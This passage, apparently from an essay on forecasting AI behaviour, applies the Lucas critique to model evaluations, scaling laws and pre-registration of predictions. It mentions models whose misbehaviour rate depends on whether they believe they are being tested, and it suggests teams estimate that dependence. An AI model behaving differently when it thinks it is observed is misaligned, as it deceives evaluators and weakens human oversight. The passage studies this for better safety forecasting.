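Such decisions complicate later forecasts. If companies hold back the models that do worst in tests, the average misbehaviour rate of released models will be lower than that of all the models they train. And if GPT-6.1 Astra never causes an incident among the public, that won't show the warning was wrong, because the warning was about what would happen after a release.

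### Relations that survive being used

Some relations still hold when people act on them. Hoffmann's group used its scaling law to plan Chinchilla, and the finished model outperformed Gopher. Lucas's argument doesn't apply to a single training run, because a network has no expectations about the developer's plan that could change how it learns. Anyone who recorded the predicted loss can compare it with the final loss.

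Lucas thought economists could predict how people respond to a policy if it followed a stable rule that everyone understood. They would have to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule instead of treating behaviour as fixed. Gao's formula similarly includes the amount of optimisation as a variable. A safety team could likewise estimate how a model's misbehaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested, and base its forecast on the rate in conversations the model believes are real.

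Checking a forecast requires the measurement to stay the same. OpenAI reports that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation method too much.

Engineers can treat a scaling law as a target. If the loss in a large run drifts above the prediction, they may stop the run, change the settings and start again. The run they finally publish will then match the curve partly because they worked to make it match. This is a sensible way to train a model, but it makes the published run a weaker test of the law. For a fair test, a company would have to record the prediction and the training recipe in advance and report the runs it abandoned.
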